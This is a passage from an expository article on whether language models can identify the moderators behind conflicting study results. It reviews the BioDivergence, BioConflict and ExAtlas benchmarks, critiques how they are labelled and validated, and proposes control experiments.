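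The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so a program that always answered "no" would beat Llama when Llama was given both documents. GPT-4o did better with two contradictory documents than with none, whichever came first, so it could often identify the correct one. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama with extra medical training, was much less affected by the incorrect documents than Llama was, but it scored slightly lower with both documents than with none.

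These results show that a model can sometimes pick the right side of a medical disagreement when forced to choose, but not whether it can identify why the documents disagree. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a moderator or a difference in effect size. In the coffee example, the incorrect document denies that coffee can "magically" make people lose weight, while the evidence for the correct answer is a meta-analysis that found caffeine might reduce weight. Both claims could be true if the effect is real but small.

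### Thirteen kinds of difference

Some tests have models name the condition that explains a disagreement. Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe *BioConflict* (Kirubakaran and Gagnier, 2026), which has 250 pairs of papers and three tasks: detecting a contradiction, extracting the contextual variables, and writing a consensus. The second task comes closest to looking for a moderator, but extracting the conditions of two studies is easier than working out which condition changed the result.

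Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, went further and had models identify the difference that best explained a disagreement. Their dataset has 11,865 pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. For each pair, a model names the type of conflict, selects from 13 kinds of contextual difference, picks the most important one and writes an explanation. The 13 kinds are:

- the patients or other population studied
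- geography
- the time period
- the laboratory test or measurement method
- the study design
- the dose or intervention
- the disease subtype
- the strain of organism
- genes, mutations or other molecular background
- the clinical setting
- the source of the samples
- the definition of the outcome
- an unknown factor that the abstract doesn't reveal

The main example concerns the antibiotic colistin and *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that can cause infections in hospitals. Laboratories measure how much colistin it takes to stop a sample from growing and compare that amount with a cutoff of 2 mg per litre. One claim is that this cutoff correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units, and the other is that it misclassifies 30% of resistant bacteria in a Thai surveillance study. Hossain and colleagues attribute the disagreement to geography, differences between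 strains and how laboratories used the test.

The two claims may not need an explanation, because the Greek one is about susceptible bacteria and the Thai one is about resistant ones. A test could correctly pass every susceptible sample and still miss 30% of the resistant ones, in the same hospital on the same day. Geography is also a weak explanation on its own, because it can only stand in for something that differs between the places, such as the strains or the laboratory methods. The example shows how easy it is to pick a moderator from a list of possible differences before establishing that there is a conflict.

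On the main test set of 842 pairs, a model the researchers trained for the task named the right type of conflict 69.3% of the time, compared with 55.2% for Mistral-7B without such training. Their F1 scores for finding conflicts that context explains were 0.40 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the relevant cases and is usually right when it reports one.

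Naming the reason for the disagreement was harder. The researchers compared more methods on an older test set, in which most pairs shared an article with the training data. The first column below shows the F1 score for selecting the contextual differences, and the second shows the percentage of cases in which the method picked the most important one.

| Method | Differences (F1) | Most important one (%) |
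|---|---|---|
| Always name the commonest kind | 0.26 | 55.2 |
| Trained model | 0.22 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.16 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 8.2 |

Always naming the most common kind of difference did about as well as the trained model and much better than either language model. So these models showed almost no ability to identify the labelled reason, even when they could recognise a conflict. They were small, and stronger models might do far better.

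The models' written explanations looked better than this when scored by similarity to the reference explanations. Qwen3-8B's averaged 0.72, where 1 means the same meaning, but only 0.37 on a measure of whether they named the labelled type of conflict and the differences behind it. Mistral's scores were 0.69 and 0.20. An explanation that blames the wrong factor can closely resemble the right one because both mention the same bacteria, drug and disagreement. Plausible but wrong explanations can therefore get high similarity scores too.

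### Labels that a small model wrote

The low scores may say as much about the labels as about the models. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the labels for the test set, and experts didn't check them all. Hossain and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B label 1,000 pairs again. The two models agreed on the type of conflict for 64% of pairs, but many agreements would occur by chance because most pairs belong to one or two common types. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

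$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.20, which implies that the two models would have agreed on about 55% of pairs by chance. Llama saw only the claims, while Qwen had also seen the abstracts, so some disagreement is understandable.

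Qwen's answers weren't very consistent between runs either. When the researchers ran it again on 100 pairs, it gave the same type of conflict for 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.46. It also named a most important difference for all 100 pairs, including 55 that it classified as not in conflict. A larger Qwen model had named one for 35 pairs in a similar sample. The smaller model also used 20 names for the kinds of difference when the prompt allowed 13, though a program removes invalid names from the released data.

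When a model's answer differs from these labels, the answer may be wrong, or it may be a better explanation. The comparison between fluent explanations and named factors has the same weakness, because it shows that the explanations differed from Qwen's labels but not how often they were wrong.

### Rediscovering a planned experiment

With social science experiments, there is sometimes a better check on a proposed moderator, because the original researchers varied the condition themselves. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExAtlas*, built a system that looks for conflicts by predicting the result of one experiment from others. It represents each experiment's treatment and outcome as a list of numbers, so that experiments with similar descriptions have similar lists. It then finds the weighted mix of earlier experiments that comes closest to the new one. If experiment *j* has weight $\alpha_j$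 and found an effect of $\tau_j$, the predicted effect is

$$\hat\tau=\sum_j\alpha_j\tau_j,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\quad\sum_j\alpha_j=1$$

If the closest mix is 60% of an experiment with an effect of +0.30 and 40% of one with an effect of +0.10, the prediction is +0.22. If the new experiment found −0.15, the system reports a conflict, and OpenAI's o3 model proposes a moderator or a broader theory that could explain it. If no mix comes close enough, the system makes no prediction.

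The system made predictions for 59 of 288 experiments in management and psychology and 531 of 1,580 education findings, and it got the direction right in 568 of these 590 cases. Most of the education findings were positive, so guessing their direction was fairly easy.

To test the explanations, four doctoral students studied 25 conflicts and proposed their own reasons before seeing o3's. They then judged whether o3's explanation pointed in the same broad direction as theirs, meaning that it named the same family of moderators or mechanisms. On average, it did in 61.5% of the 13 management and psychology cases and 80.6% of the 12 education cases. Explanations that matched in this sense could still differ in important details, and the students and the model could also agree on a familiar idea that is wrong.

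The 13 management and psychology cases were less independent than they looked. To obtain them, Bao and colleagues had loosened the system's standard for a close match. In every case, experiments from the target's own paper made up 73% to 99% of the weighted mix. The conflicts largely reflected conditions that the original researchers had chosen to vary, and they had already explained the conflicts in their papers.

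One such case came from a hiring experiment by Lee and colleagues (not the group behind *AmbigDocs*). Participants rated candidates who were 25 or 50 years old for two kinds of department, each with either a cooperative or a competitive culture. The table shows which candidate they favored.

| | Cooperative culture | Competitive culture |
|---|---|---|
| Creative work (product design) | Younger | Older |
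| Stable work (corporate strategy) | Older | Younger |

The effect of the kind of work depends on the culture, so a test that has a model name the single most important difference would miss this interaction. Lee and colleagues propose that people prefer a capable colleague when they will cooperate and a less capable one when they will compete. Because stereotypes portray older people as less creative, an older product designer seems like a weaker rival.

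One student suggested that the industry mattered, which is roughly the difference between the departments but doesn't explain the reversal between cultures. The o3 model described the full pattern, but its prompt contained all four results, and it had very likely seen the paper in training. We can't tell from this case whether it worked out the explanation or remembered it.

o3 did add an idea that isn't in the paper, that the effect of competition depends on what people compete over. It suggested that competition over speed favors younger candidates, while being accountable for results favors older ones. Extending Lee and colleagues' theory to speed gives the opposite prediction, because people would see a slower, older candidate as the weaker rival and prefer that candidate. An experiment that varied how a company describes the competition could decide between the two explanations. Until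 someone runs it, o3's idea is a hypothesis that several experts found plausible. Bao and colleagues therefore call this part of their system "a generator, not a verifier".

### How to catch an invented moderator

A model's explanation should at least depend on the evidence it cites. Hossain and colleagues tested this by editing the context of a pair of studies to remove the suspected source of disagreement, for example by giving both studies the same location. If an explanation had attributed the disagreement to location, it should then change. Across 871 edits, Mistral-7B responded as expected 74.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B 67.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a fixed template.

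This test can catch a model that repeats a stock explanation regardless of the studies' content, but it can't establish that geography caused the disagreement, because editing the text doesn't change what would have happened in a laboratory. A model could attribute disagreements to geography whenever two locations differ, pass the test, and be wrong about the biology every time. The test also relied on the dataset's unreliable labels to determine which factor to remove.

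A useful control would be to take two studies that found the same thing, reverse one of the results in the prompt, and ask the model why they disagree. The disagreement has no true moderator, so any condition the model confidently names as the cause is invented. A careful model could still list possible explanations, as long as it presented them as guesses. The studies would have to be obscure or fictional so that the model couldn't recall the original result.

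The opposite control uses a moderator that researchers have already confirmed by varying it within one experiment. The experimenter would give the model the separate results, hide the original explanation and check whether the model finds the moderator. The hiring case resembles this control, except that o3 may have remembered the paper. Together, the two controls would measure how often a model finds a real moderator and how often it invents one. Both rates are needed because a model could do well on the first by always naming a moderator, or on the second by never naming one.

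A model is less able to pass a test by sounding plausible if it has to make a prediction. If the kind of cell determines how oxLDL affects cytochrome c, an experiment that treats both kinds identically should still find opposite effects, whereas the difference should disappear if the cause is the dose. A model that proposes a moderator could therefore be asked to predict the result of a study it hasn't seen, as forecasters did with the moderators of infants' preference for sing-song speech. Giving the model time to reason would be fair, because no amount of reasoning reveals an unknown result. Bao and colleagues recommend testing their system on conflicts between different papers, preferably papers published after the model's training ended.
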